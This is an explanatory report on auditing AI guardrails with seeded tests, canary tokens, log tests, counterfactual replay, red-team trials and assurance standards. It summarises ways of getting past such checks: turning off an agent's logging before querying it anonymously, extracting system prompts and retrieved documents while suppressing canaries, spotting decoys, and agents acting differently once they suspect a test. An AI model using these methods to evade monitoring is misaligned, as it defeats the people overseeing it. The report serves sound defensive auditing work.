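| Test | What the tester plants | What the tester looks for |
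|---|---|---|
| Seeded test | A forbidden input or action | The control blocks it and the log records the block |
| Canary token | A unique string, file or credential among protected data | The token turning up in a prompt, an answer or an outside request, which reveals a leak |
| Log test | A harmless, permitted action | The log entry that the documentation promises |

A successful seeded test shows that the log records blocked actions, but not whether it would record an action that the control failed to block. An auditor has to check this separately before treating a lack of such entries as evidence that nothing got through.

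### The missing events in Copilot Studio

In August 2025, Datadog Security Labs tested the audit log in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft's documentation lists the administrative actions that the log records by default. The researchers created an agent, changed its authentication and logging settings, shared it and published it. Half an hour later, the log showed the agent's creation and an API call, but none of the other four actions. The researchers waited 24 hours for late entries, and none arrived.

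An attacker with editing rights could have used those four actions to remove the agent's login requirement, turn off its conversation logging and publish the changes, and then questioned the agent anonymously about internal data. The audit log would not have recorded the conversation either, because it covers Copilot interactions only for signed-in users.

Datadog reported the gap on 2 September, and by mid-October its retest found all four events in the log. In November, two were missing again. By January, one of the two appeared some of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog had also reported a fifth event. Microsoft said logging for that event worked as intended, and changed the documentation instead.

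A firm that tested its log once in October would have seen it pass, even though the log was losing events a month later. A single test can also easily miss an intermittent fault. If a log records an event half the time, one test has a 50% chance of passing, while five tests have only about a 3% chance of all passing. Log tests therefore need several repetitions, and a new round after each update.

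### Running a seeded test

Suppose a support agent may not refund more than €100 without approval, and an auditor wants to test that rule. The auditor should:

1. Choose placements from the list of routes, so that forbidden requests arrive through the chat window, retrieved files, tool results and every other route the claim covers.
2. Make each request unique, and keep a register of its route, date and expected outcome.
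3. Run the tests on the production system, with the settings that customers get.
4. Keep the schedule from the team that runs the agent.
5. Match every request to its block record, and check the payment system for a refund.
6. Remove whatever the tests left behind.

Repeating the same test prompt can make a control look better than it is. Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source tools for detecting attacks on language models, can add prompts they detect to a database of known attacks, which makes repeats easier to catch. For *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) switched this feature off to avoid distorting their results. An auditor testing a live system may not be able to do so and should therefore vary the wording of the prompts.

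In production, any test request that the control misses takes effect, so each one should be harmless if it succeeds. A refund can go to a card the auditor controls, and a forbidden email can go to the auditor's own address. It also helps to start with one request that the control must refuse and log, as Toyoda and colleagues do before each guardscope run.

A team that knows when a test is scheduled could switch a rule from monitoring to enforcing just for the test. Someone senior outside the team should still know about it, or a planted request that gets past the control may set off a real incident response.

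Each request can then end in one of four ways:

| Block record | Refund at Stripe | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The control and the log both worked |
| Yes | Yes | The control returned a denial that didn't stop the refund |
| No | No | Something else stopped the request, or the log lost the block |
| No | Yes | The control missed the request, or the log lost a block that failed |

The third result doesn't by itself show that the control worked, even though no money moved. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents made 90 attempts to export protected records and none succeeded. But every attempt went to an address that didn't exist, so the failures provide little evidence about whether the defence works.

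Cleaning up after a test includes deleting planted requests from conversation memory, caches and search indexes, where a real customer's question might retrieve them. The operator should also exclude the tests from its statistics, or 300 planted requests will appear on a dashboard as 300 prevented attacks. It should keep the register of planted items after the test ends, because restoring a backup can bring a planted file back.

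### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the control blocks and logs all 300 requests. If its true miss rate is *q*, and the tests are independent, the chance of a result this clean is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If a control missed more than about 1% of planted inputs, it would get through 300 tests without a miss less than one time in twenty, so 300 clean tests put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate. For *n* clean tests, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A single miss in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. An auditor who responds to a miss by running new batches until one is clean can't apply the formula to that batch alone.

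The bound applies only to inputs like those tested. If all 300 requests came through the chat window, the auditor has learned nothing about how the control handles retrieved files. Spreading the requests evenly over six routes leaves 50 per route, which raises the bound for each route to about 6%. Three hundred rewordings of one attack are much weaker evidence than 300 different attacks, because the control may catch all the rewordings for the same reason.

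Even a 1% miss rate may not be good enough against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

### How many canaries it takes

Canary tokens are older than language models. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea through honeywords, which are decoy entries in a password database that alert the server if a thief tries to use one. A modern token may be an ordinary string that the operator has to search for in prompts, answers and outgoing requests. It may also be a web address or credential that alerts its owner when someone uses it, even outside the operator's systems.

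Zeltser advises planting tokens where attackers expect to find something valuable but legitimate users rarely look, and suggests adding a fake tool server to an agent's configuration. Each token should be different, so that a leaked token can be traced to where it was planted.

The choice of token matters because language models reword text. *ContextLeak* (2025) tests models with strings of 64 random hexadecimal digits, strings of rare word fragments, and false statements such as "The sun rises in the west." A random string is almost impossible to produce by chance, so finding one is strong evidence of a leak, but a model that summarises a document will probably leave it out. A false statement could still appear in a summary, but an exact-text search would miss it if the model reworded it.

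Suppose a leak touches a random share *f* of the records, and a canary in a leaked record fires with probability *r*. If the canaries fire independently, the chance that all *k* of them stay silent is

(1 − *fr*)ᵏ

With 100 canaries and a leak of 5% of records, the chance of getting no alert is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, if every leaked canary triggers one. If each leaked canary triggers an alert only half the time, the chance rises to 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. Small leaks are much harder to detect. If somebody takes ten records out of 100,000, there is a 99% chance of getting no alert from any of the 100 canaries, even if they work perfectly.

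The formula also assumes that the canaries don't share a weakness. If there is a 10% chance that the alarm they all depend on is broken, the chance that the 5% leak triggers no alert is at least 10%, however many canaries are planted.

For planted credentials, Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a related formula. If an attacker takes one credential at random from *m* real ones and *k* decoys, and the detector misses a leaked decoy with probability *β*, the chance of detection is

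*k*(1 − *β*) / (*m* + *k*)

If an attacker tries one credential at random from a set of two real ones and eight decoys, and the alert misses 1% of decoy uses, the chance of detection is about 79%. That chance can fall to zero if anything in the context shows the attacker which credentials are real.

### Leaks that canaries missed

Experiments with language models suggest that *r* can be far below one. Gakh and Bahsi tested Vigil and Rebuff with 11,000 prompts that had made a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Both tools put a random string, the canary, in front of the instructions and raise an alarm if it appears in an answer. Vigil's canary caught none of the leaks, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% of leaks of any type.

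The model had repeated its instructions without the canary. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model didn't treat the string as part of the instructions, and that the symbols around Vigil's string made it look like a programmer's comment. They changed Rebuff's version to tell the model to include the string whenever someone asked for its instructions. The changed version caught 41% to 94% of leaks, depending on the type of attack. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the rates may be quite different for current models. Leaking the instructions once on purpose would have been enough to show that the default canary didn't work.

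Attackers can also hide a canary deliberately. In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put canaries into documents that a model retrieves. Searching the model's answers for the canaries detected 98.2% of ordinary attempts to extract the documents, but only 51.8% when the attacker tried to suppress the canary and 23.4% when the attacker disguised the output.

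The solution is to run a second copy of each request with an added instruction to reveal the canaries. If too few appear, something in the user's request is probably suppressing them, and the system treats that as an attack. This raised detection to 94.1% and 95.6% in the two harder cases, with false alarms on at most 0.15% of harmless questions, but used about 1.9 times as much computation.

Chauhan and Revankar found that searching answers for planted credentials caught 30% of single-message attacks. It caught only 6% of 50 synthetic conversations in which the attacker drew a secret out gradually. Their detector also didn't search the arguments of tool calls, where many agents mainly use credentials. An operator with the same gap could miss a credential sent out in a web request.

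Canaries can also go unrecovered because the attack was weak. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Mind the Hook*, planted 50 unique email addresses in a set of documents and tried to extract them, repeating the test three times. They recovered none of the 150 with a defence that replaced names and addresses, and 53 without it. The defence clearly helped, but the attack missed almost two-thirds of the canaries even without it. Testing only the defended system would have made it look as if the defence had prevented all 150 leaks.

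### Whether attackers touch the decoys

A decoy credential is useful only if the attacker tries it. Thinkst, which sells such decoys, argues in *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) that AI agents pursue their goals so persistently that decoys catch them at least as easily as they catch people. Ghifiardi's experiments only partly support this argument. In two exploratory runs, an agent found a real key that the system had leaked, used it to export the records and ignored every decoy nearby.

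Ghifiardi then closed the leak and, in one set-up, put a canary key in its place. A small model attacked each of three set-ups 20 times:

| Set-up | Sessions with records exported | Sessions where the canary triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | No canary |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | No canary |
| Leak closed, canary key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The canary detected the attack in 19 of 20 sessions, but all the prevention came from closing the leak, so it would be wrong to credit the canary with 19 prevented thefts. In the remaining session, the agent saw the canary key but tried a different credential, so the attack raised no alarm. With only 20 sessions, Ghifiardi calculates that an attacker might still succeed up to 16.1% of the time against either closed set-up.

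In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) planted fake credentials, but these never triggered in their standard tests because the agents had no reason to open the files that held them. AgentShield also uses fake tools and a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts. Together, the tools and the list caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Across all attack attempts, the list fired 120 times and the fake tools fired 15 times. An attack that emailed sensitive data to an approved contact would not have set off any of these detectors.

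Old attacks are a poor test of a control. When Rassul and Rashid tried a second set of published attacks, fewer than 1% worked on current models, which left almost nothing to detect. A firm that takes its seeded tests from such a set may get a perfect result even with the guardrail switched off, because the model itself refuses the requests. The block record should therefore show which component refused each request.

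Agents may also recognise a test. Tracebit, another company that sells canaries, ran 951 attacks by AI agents on a live AWS environment. Of the agents that gained administrator access, 95.9% tripped a canary before their first critical action. But when Tracebit told agents that there might be deception, the rate of full compromise fell from 20% to 3%. If an agent under test suspects a trap, the operator may conclude that the system is safer than it is.

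Recognizing a trap can also help an attacker avoid the alarm. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attack agent that correctly identified decoy systems in 97% of cases when its prompt listed specific clues, and in 19% when it didn't. Tracebit says one possible clue is a credential that nobody has used for six months. But Rassul and Rashid's agents still called the fake tools 87 times in tests where the attack warned them that a tool was a trap.

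An alarm doesn't always mean an attack. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key picked up the canary key and used it instead, and the system cut off its access. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), by contrast, says that any call to a decoy tool confirms an attack, because no harmless request would lead to one. Rassul and Rashid had no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.79%. Before reporting a breach, an operator should find out which agent touched the token and why.

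### When the alarm is broken

*From Lure to Alert* (O'Donnell, 2026) describes a Microsoft 365 pilot in which canaries covered search terms such as "password", "payroll" and "credentials". The defenders had turned off the alerts for "invoice" and "wire". An intruder then ran only two searches, one for each of those terms. O'Donnell concludes that attackers don't always behave like the professional testers defenders have in mind.

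Defences can be inactive in less visible ways. Li and colleagues found that three of the defences they wrote for their own benchmark contained an unfinished step that returned the model's answer unchanged. These defences still improved one privacy score because they changed which documents the model retrieved. Anyone who looked only at that score would have thought the defences also protected the text of the answers.

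Checking an alarm requires setting it off. Shaw deliberately weakened a database to make sure the checker could find missing records. An operator can likewise use one of its own decoy credentials and see whether the alert reaches a person. The test fails if the alert stops in an unread mailbox. The operator should test every type of token and every place where it searches for them, since an alarm that works for emails may not work for tool calls.

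The dates of these tests limit the period for which an operator can count a lack of alerts as evidence. If the alarm worked on 7 March and failed on 14 March, it could have broken at any time between those dates. Unless another record shows that it was still working after 7 March, the auditor should treat the lack of canary alerts as evidence only up to that date.

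## Measuring what would have happened without the control

Planted requests can show how often a control catches known violations, but not how much harm it prevents among real users. Measuring the prevented harm requires comparing what happened with the control on to what would have happened with it off.

### Why nobody observes both outcomes

Statisticians describe this comparison with potential outcomes. For a request *i*, let *Yᵢ*(0) be 1 if harm follows when the system allows the request, and 0 otherwise. Let *Yᵢ*(1) be the corresponding value when the system blocks it. A block prevents a harm when *Yᵢ*(0) = 1 and *Yᵢ*(1) = 0. Since the system either allows or blocks a given request, nobody can observe both values.

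D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses lending to illustrate the problem. A lender who refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Someone who never got a loan can't default on it, but a user can reword a request that a guardrail blocked and try again, so harm can still follow a block and *Yᵢ*(1) isn't always 0.

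An operator can estimate the average difference between outcomes with and without the control over many requests. That difference reflects the harms the control prevented minus any it caused. Estimating prevented and caused harms separately requires an extra assumption. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which discusses judges' bail decisions, gives monotonicity as an example. Here, monotonicity would mean that the control never causes a harm.

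In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers compared 300 runs of a coding agent under a guardrail with runs of the same agent without it. They judged that the guardrail prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs and introduced one in seven. Some of both kinds of difference may be chance, because an agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task. Running the unguarded agent twice on every task would show how often its behavior changes without a guardrail.

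### From 2,000 blocks to 54 prevented harms

Suppose a chatbot's guardrail blocks 2,000 requests in a month. The rates below are invented, but an operator could measure each of them:

| Step | Share kept | Left | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests | | 2,000 | The block log |
| The request really broke the policy | 60% | 1,200 | People review a random sample of 200 |
| The model would have answered it | 15% | 180 | Replay with the guardrail off |
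| The answer would have been usable | 50% | 90 | Experts grade the replayed answers |
| The user doesn't succeed on another attempt | 60% | 54 | Follow the same users' later requests |

The guardrail prevented about 54 usable answers to forbidden requests, or 2.7% of the number of blocks. The operator probably can't tell whether any of the users who made those requests would have gone on to hurt someone.

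The review sample adds some uncertainty. If 120 of 200 sampled blocks are true violations, the 95% interval for the true share is about 53% to 67%, which puts the estimate of usable answers prevented between 48 and 60. Uncertainty in the other rates can change the estimate much more. If the model alone would have refused 95% of the violations instead of 85%, the guardrail prevented only 18 usable answers, and at 75% it prevented 90. Reporting "48 to 60" would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

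Each rate also has to apply to the requests that remain after the previous step, so a model's refusal rate on a public set of harmful prompts is no substitute for its refusal rate on this month's blocked violations.

The human review can't be skipped. According to *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a guardrail's block rate, or its rate of disagreement with another policy, can't serve as an error rate, because measuring errors requires examples with established correct answers. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tried to estimate from the outside whether a guardrail's decisions were correct. Its estimates were useful for ranking decisions by how doubtful they were, but not necessarily for estimating overall accuracy. An operator could use such a ranking to find mistakes, but should still draw the sample of 200 at random.

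The step from 1,200 to 180 may look too harsh, since it gives most of the credit to the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured this directly by sending the same 100 harmful requests to two models, with and without each of two guardrails:

| Guardrail | Model | Requests blocked | Harmful answers without the guardrail | Harmful answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
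| WildGuard | InternVL3 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| WildGuard | Pixtral | 100 | 45 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | InternVL3 | 81 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Pixtral | 81 | 45 | 9 |

WildGuard's log would look the same in front of either model, but WildGuard prevented nine times as many harmful answers on Pixtral as on InternVL3. Llama Guard's 81 blocks in front of InternVL3 did not change the total number of harmful answers. When the attacker disguised the requests, WildGuard blocked only 28 to 30 of every 100, and harmful answers fell by 9 to 20. Undisguised requests produced more blocks, but on InternVL3 those blocks were less effective at preventing harmful answers.

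Many answers would also be of little use because the disguises attackers use to evade a control can make the model less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two attacks that split up a request and scramble the answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. Attackers who evade a control this way may receive wrong instructions, though a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

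### What the allowed requests can't show

The requests that the guardrail allowed are not a reliable substitute for the replay when estimating *Yᵢ*(0). Their outcomes are on record, but the guardrail allowed them because they looked safer than the ones it blocked. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the system under evaluation determines which outcomes are observed.

Payment companies have long had the same problem with fraud. Stripe tells merchants in its advice on fraud rules that they can't know which blocked charges would have been fraudulent. According to the abstract of a talk about Stripe's models on the website of PyData, a data conference, a model trained only on charges with known outcomes would have too few examples of fraud and would "forget" how to detect it. A guardrail retrained on the traffic it allowed could get worse in the same way.

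Selective labels make it easier to evaluate a stricter rule than a looser one. A stricter rule would block some requests that the current rule allowed, and the operator can look up what happened after those. If a looser rule would release 300 of the 2,000 blocked requests, nobody knows what their outcomes would be, so the records alone are consistent with any number of harms from 0 to 300. D'Amour derives the same kind of bound for lending, where the uncertainty is proportional to the share of applicants whom the loan officers refused but the new system would accept. The operator has to create new evidence to narrow the range.

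### Five ways to make the comparison

| Design | What the operator compares | Main assumption | Ethical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in a sandbox | Blocked requests and what the model does with them when the control is off | The sandbox matches the original conditions | Somebody has to store the blocked requests and any harmful answers |
| Log-only mode | Requests that the control would have blocked and what followed | Users behave as they would with no control | Every violation gets through |
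| Random holdout | A random few would-be blocks that the system allows and the rest | Allowing one request doesn't affect the others | The operator knowingly lets some violations through |
| Staggered rollout | Groups that have the control and groups still waiting | Without the control, all groups would have changed alike | Some users wait longer for protection |
| Red-team trial | Testers attacking with the control on and off | Testers resemble real attackers | Successful attacks produce dangerous material |

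#### Replay

Replay suits language models unusually well because a model can answer the same prompt with the guardrail on and off, as often as the operator likes. D'Amour points out that nobody can observe how a loan officer would have decided the same case under different conditions. To replay a request, the operator needs the original model version, conversation history, retrieved files and tool results, as well as simulated tools so that no real email or refund goes out. If the operator kept only fingerprints of blocked prompts to protect privacy, it can't replay them.

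The guardrail must also receive exactly what it would receive in production. Zhang and colleagues found that WildGuard blocked 98 of 100 attacks when given the plain request behind each one, but only 28 to 30 when given the disguised versions. Benchmarks often store both versions side by side, so a carelessly written test program can send the plain one without anyone noticing.

Anthropic used replay in early 2025 to work out which of its defences was doing the work. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that stop Claude from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They took a random tenth of the queries from a red-teaming programme, in which outsiders had been paid to attack the system, and measured how often each set-up gave a harmful answer:

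| Set-up | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
| Model with safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and an input filter | 2% |
| Safety training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

Without the filters, users would have had the model with safety training, so the filters' effect is the drop in attack success from 14% to 0.5%. Of every 100 attack queries, 86 would have failed even without the filters.

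The true benefit was probably larger, because the low starting figure likely came from testers rewording their questions to get past the filters, which made the answers less harmful. Without filters, they could have asked directly. Replay reuses the same attacks, so it can't show what people would have typed in a system that never blocked them, or whether a blocked user later succeeded some other way.

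#### Log-only mode and random holdouts

Log-only mode is the monitor mode described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues used it to test a newer version of Anthropic's filters on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The filters would have refused 0.05% of requests, so they would have mistakenly blocked at most 1 request in 2,000. This rate doesn't show how much harm the filters would have prevented, which somebody would have to judge by reading the answers that went out.

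Log-only mode is fine for a new control that nobody relies on yet, but switching a working control to log-only removes its protection from everyone. If an older control stays on during the test, the test measures only what the new one adds.

A random holdout exposes fewer people because the operator still blocks most of the requests that the control flags and lets through only a small random share. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about Stripe's fraud detection, Manapat recommends adding such randomness in production to evaluate the current model and to collect unbiased training data for the next one.

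A small holdout can miss a real effect. At the funnel's rates, 4.5% of flagged requests would lead to a usable answer if the system allowed them, and 1.8% still would if it blocked them, because some retries succeed. The difference is 2.7 percentage points. If the operator holds out 100 of the 2,000 flagged requests, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the operator could easily see no effect. Holding out 400 reduces the margin to about 2 points, but also releases about 11 usable answers that the guardrail would have prevented.

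Letting some violations through in a holdout may be acceptable for a rule against off-topic questions, or for refunds of a few euros. It isn't acceptable for weapons instructions or sexual images of children, where the operator should use replay or a red-team trial instead. The operator should also assign users to the holdout, rather than single requests. Otherwise a user can repeat a blocked request until it lands in the holdout.

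#### Staggered rollout

Many firms already introduce controls region by region, and choosing the order at random turns this into an experiment. Suppose confirmed incidents fall from 40 to 22 per million requests in a region that gets the control, and from 42 to 35 in a region still waiting for it. The better estimate of what the control prevented is 11 incidents per million, which is the drop of 18 in the first region minus the drop of 7 in the region without the control. A before-and-after comparison of the first region alone would give 18.

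This design can detect deterrence, which the others mostly miss. If people stop trying because they know about the control, the control prevents harm without blocking anything, and the number of blocks may even fall. But if attackers move from the protected region to the unprotected one, the comparison counts displaced harm as prevented harm.

Both regions must also count incidents in the same way. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes this problem for self-driving cars, where safety claims draw on crash reports, mileage analyses and records of the system disengaging, which all measure different things. A firm that improves its incident reporting when it adds a guardrail could record more incidents even if the guardrail works.

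### Red-team trials

In a red-team trial, testers try to get forbidden results with the control on and with it off, keeping everything else the same. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) offers a template for robots and similar agents. It plugs each guardrail into the same agent and measures how often unsafe instructions get past, how often the guardrail blocks safe ones, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, and how much the guardrail slows it down.

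#### Anthropic's classifiers

In the best-known result from Sharma and colleagues, an automated test with requests about chemical weapons, their filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to under 5%. The 86% is much higher than the 14% in the replay partly because the researchers had removed every prompt that failed against a model without safeguards. The two tests also used different questions and grading rules. The 86% is a fair baseline for measuring what filters do against attacks that are known to work, but applying it to ordinary traffic would greatly overstate the harm prevented per blocked request.

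The human trial tested a different system from the one that looked practical to deploy. An estimated 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype, and nobody got it to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. But that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. The testers never attacked the later version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

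In one case from the trial, the output filter correctly flagged an answer, but a fault in the deployment sent users up to 128 more tokens after the flag. The report of this case at first seemed to show a complete bypass of the system.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported on a much cheaper system. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers of the previous generation had found 13 in 695,000 attempts.

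This is strong evidence that the new filters are hard to beat, but weaker evidence that they are harder to beat than the old ones. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up at most one weakness about 12% of the time. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original system, but the 0.38% was an increase over the unguarded model's rate. The paper's own version of the previous generation had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

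#### Bounded Agents

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tested a permission system for agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while malicious instructions try to divert them. The system tracks what an agent has already done, so it can stop an agent from reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider, even if each action is allowed on its own.

Muruaga didn't wait for the agent to be fooled. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker had complete control of the model. It ran 609 pairs of a task and an attack, each with and without the permission system, for 1,218 runs in total:

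| Type of attack | Success without the control | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data or removing users | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating bookings, calendars or payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without the control. Attempts to remove a user from a Slack workspace never succeeded, with or without the permission system, so it can't be credited with preventing them. Counting every denial as a prevented attack might have wrongly included all of these cases.

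Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the control. In 14 of them, the malicious action was of the same kind as the user's task. For example, an agent with permission to create calendar events could also create the attacker's event. The other four attacks deleted files, which was possible because nobody had written a rule against reading a file and then deleting it. An operator can add the missing rule fairly easily, but the calendar problem needs a control that examines what each event contains.

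These results measure the control alone, which is useful for comparing controls but leaves out the model's own resistance to attacks. Muruaga cites a competition in which attacks succeeded against 13 leading models 0.5% to 8.5% of the time, and a benchmark on which they succeeded against six models in 13% to 43% of cases. At the competition's rates, 1,000 malicious instructions would lead to 5 to 85 successful attacks, which is the most that even a perfect control could prevent.

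### Attackers who adapt

Muruaga's main test used fixed attacks, but real attackers can revise an attack after it is denied. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) both found that controls that looked strong against fixed attacks did much worse once attackers could adapt to them.

A guard can still help after attackers adapt to it. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) let the attacker work against the finished guard, which still reduced successful attacks in all six categories tested. But the reduction was large for attacks on private data and small for some others. An average over all six would have hidden the categories where the guard helped little, which are the ones an attacker should try next.

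Potential-outcomes analysis normally assumes that what happens to one request doesn't depend on how the system treated another. Adaptation also breaks this assumption, for example when an attacker learns from each block or posts a working method for others to copy. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the case where a decision rule both hides some outcomes and changes the people it applies to.

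In a red-team trial, each group of testers should develop its own attacks against the set-up it faces, with the same time and budget as the others. The resulting estimate of prevented harm goes out of date, so the operator should repeat the trial after attackers have had time to study the control. If the estimated effect shrinks while the number of blocks stays level, a dashboard that counts only blocks won't show the change.

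### Estimating the violations nobody caught

The funnel starts from blocks, so it leaves out violations that the control missed. These are often too rare to find by reviewing a random sample of allowed requests. If 100,000 allowed requests contain eight violations, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain none.

Capture-recapture can help. Biologists use it to count animals they can't see, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. They tag and release some animals, then later catch a second group. The share of the second group that has tags is roughly the share of the whole population they caught the first time.

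Suppose two detectors examine the same month of traffic. Detector A finds 80 violations, detector B finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. A found 48 of B's 60, or 80%. If A also finds 80% of all violations, its 80 must be 80% of 100. In general,

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Together the detectors found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different violations out of an estimated 100, so they missed about eight. A correction for small samples changes the estimated total to 99.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 92 to 108, so the detectors could have missed anywhere from zero to about 16.

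Both detectors must see all the traffic. If the guardrail blocks a request before the second detector can examine it, the lists won't overlap properly and the formula's result is meaningless. Running both detectors on stored copies of the traffic avoids this. People also have to confirm each finding, because false alarms on one list make the total too high. If A's list included 20 false alarms that B didn't share, the formula would give a total of 125.

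#### When both detectors miss the same things

The formula assumes that A is no more likely to find a violation that B found than one that B missed. Detectors rarely behave like that, because some violations are harder for everyone. Suppose there are 200 violations, half of them obvious and half well disguised:

| | Violations | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 |
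| Disguised | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 110 | 90 | 74 |

The estimate is 110 × 90 / 74, or about 134. The detectors found 126 between them, so the operator would report about eight unseen violations when there are actually 74. If neither detector could find any disguised violations, the estimate would leave them out, however many there were.

Theodoro tested the same method on agents' actions that were missing from logs and found that its accuracy depended heavily on which records it used. When the estimate combined two logs with a record of the system's final state, its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, not counting 23 that Theodoro excluded for technical faults. With only the two logs, which the same outage could interrupt, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates were on average 54 actions too low. In simulations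 where the records lost certain actions together slightly more often than others, the interval usually missed the true number, and nothing in the result showed the error.

Combining detectors that work differently therefore helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that two classifiers that read the conversation's text agreed with each other more than independent classifiers would, and that a probe reading the protected model's internal activity overlapped less with them. A text classifier and a probe are a better pair than two text classifiers, though a request that fools both will still go uncounted. Unless the operator has a good reason to think the detectors fail independently, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

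### The cost of false blocks

In the funnel, 800 of the 2,000 blocks were mistakes, or about 15 wrong refusals for every usable harmful answer prevented. If the model alone would have refused 95% of the violations, the ratio rises to about 44 to 1. Whether either ratio is acceptable depends on the harm, since it would be easy to justify for blocking nerve agent instructions but hard for blocking rude jokes.

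A control can look safer because it refuses more. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard caught every undisguised attack but also blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests and 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen because they looked dangerous. Llama Guard 3 caught 81 attacks and blocked 1 of the ordinary requests and 10 of the dangerous-looking ones. In front of Pixtral, which answered many harmful requests, WildGuard prevented nine more harmful answers per 100 attacks than Llama Guard 3 did. The better choice depends on what share of requests are attacks. If only one request in 10,000 is an attack, WildGuard would wrongly refuse over a thousand more requests than Llama Guard 3 for each extra attack it blocked.

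Controls on agents can leave tasks unfinished. Across 949 task-and-attack pairs, Muruaga's permission system lowered the task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person granting approval. With simulated approval, the completion rate was unchanged for travel tasks but fell by 13 points for Slack tasks.

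Operators tend to underestimate these harms because other people bear them. D'Amour notes that a lender loses money when a borrower defaults, but the harm from wrongly refusing a loan falls mostly on the applicant and never appears in the repayment data. Likewise, a harmful answer can end up in the news, but the operator may never hear from a nurse who gets no reply to a question about an overdose. The sample of 200 reviewed blocks is often the only place where an operator will find such cases, so the reviewers should count the mistaken blocks and estimate how much each one harmed the user.

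## How an outside auditor reaches and words an opinion

Even when an operator measures its blocks and mistakes honestly, buyers, courts and regulators usually want an outsider's opinion. Accountants have written rules for giving one, and those rules apply well to claims about AI controls. But an auditor can fully comply with some of them without testing whether a log that shows no failures would have recorded one.

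### What the auditor settles before starting

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the main international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial accounts. Before accepting a job, the auditor must determine that the criteria are suitable and must expect to be able to obtain the evidence. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The agent handles refunds responsibly" is not reliable, because two auditors could apply it to the same refund and disagree. A reliable criterion would be "The approval service must approve a refund before payment."

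Under ISAE 3000, the auditor must also turn down a job if the operator refuses to hand over its gateway's log and the auditor doesn't expect to be able to reach a conclusion without it, unless the law requires the auditor to accept. If the law requires an audit that doesn't meet the standard's preconditions, the report may not claim to follow the standard. A buyer who reads that an audit was "informed by ISAE 3000" should therefore ask whether the auditor claims to have complied with it.

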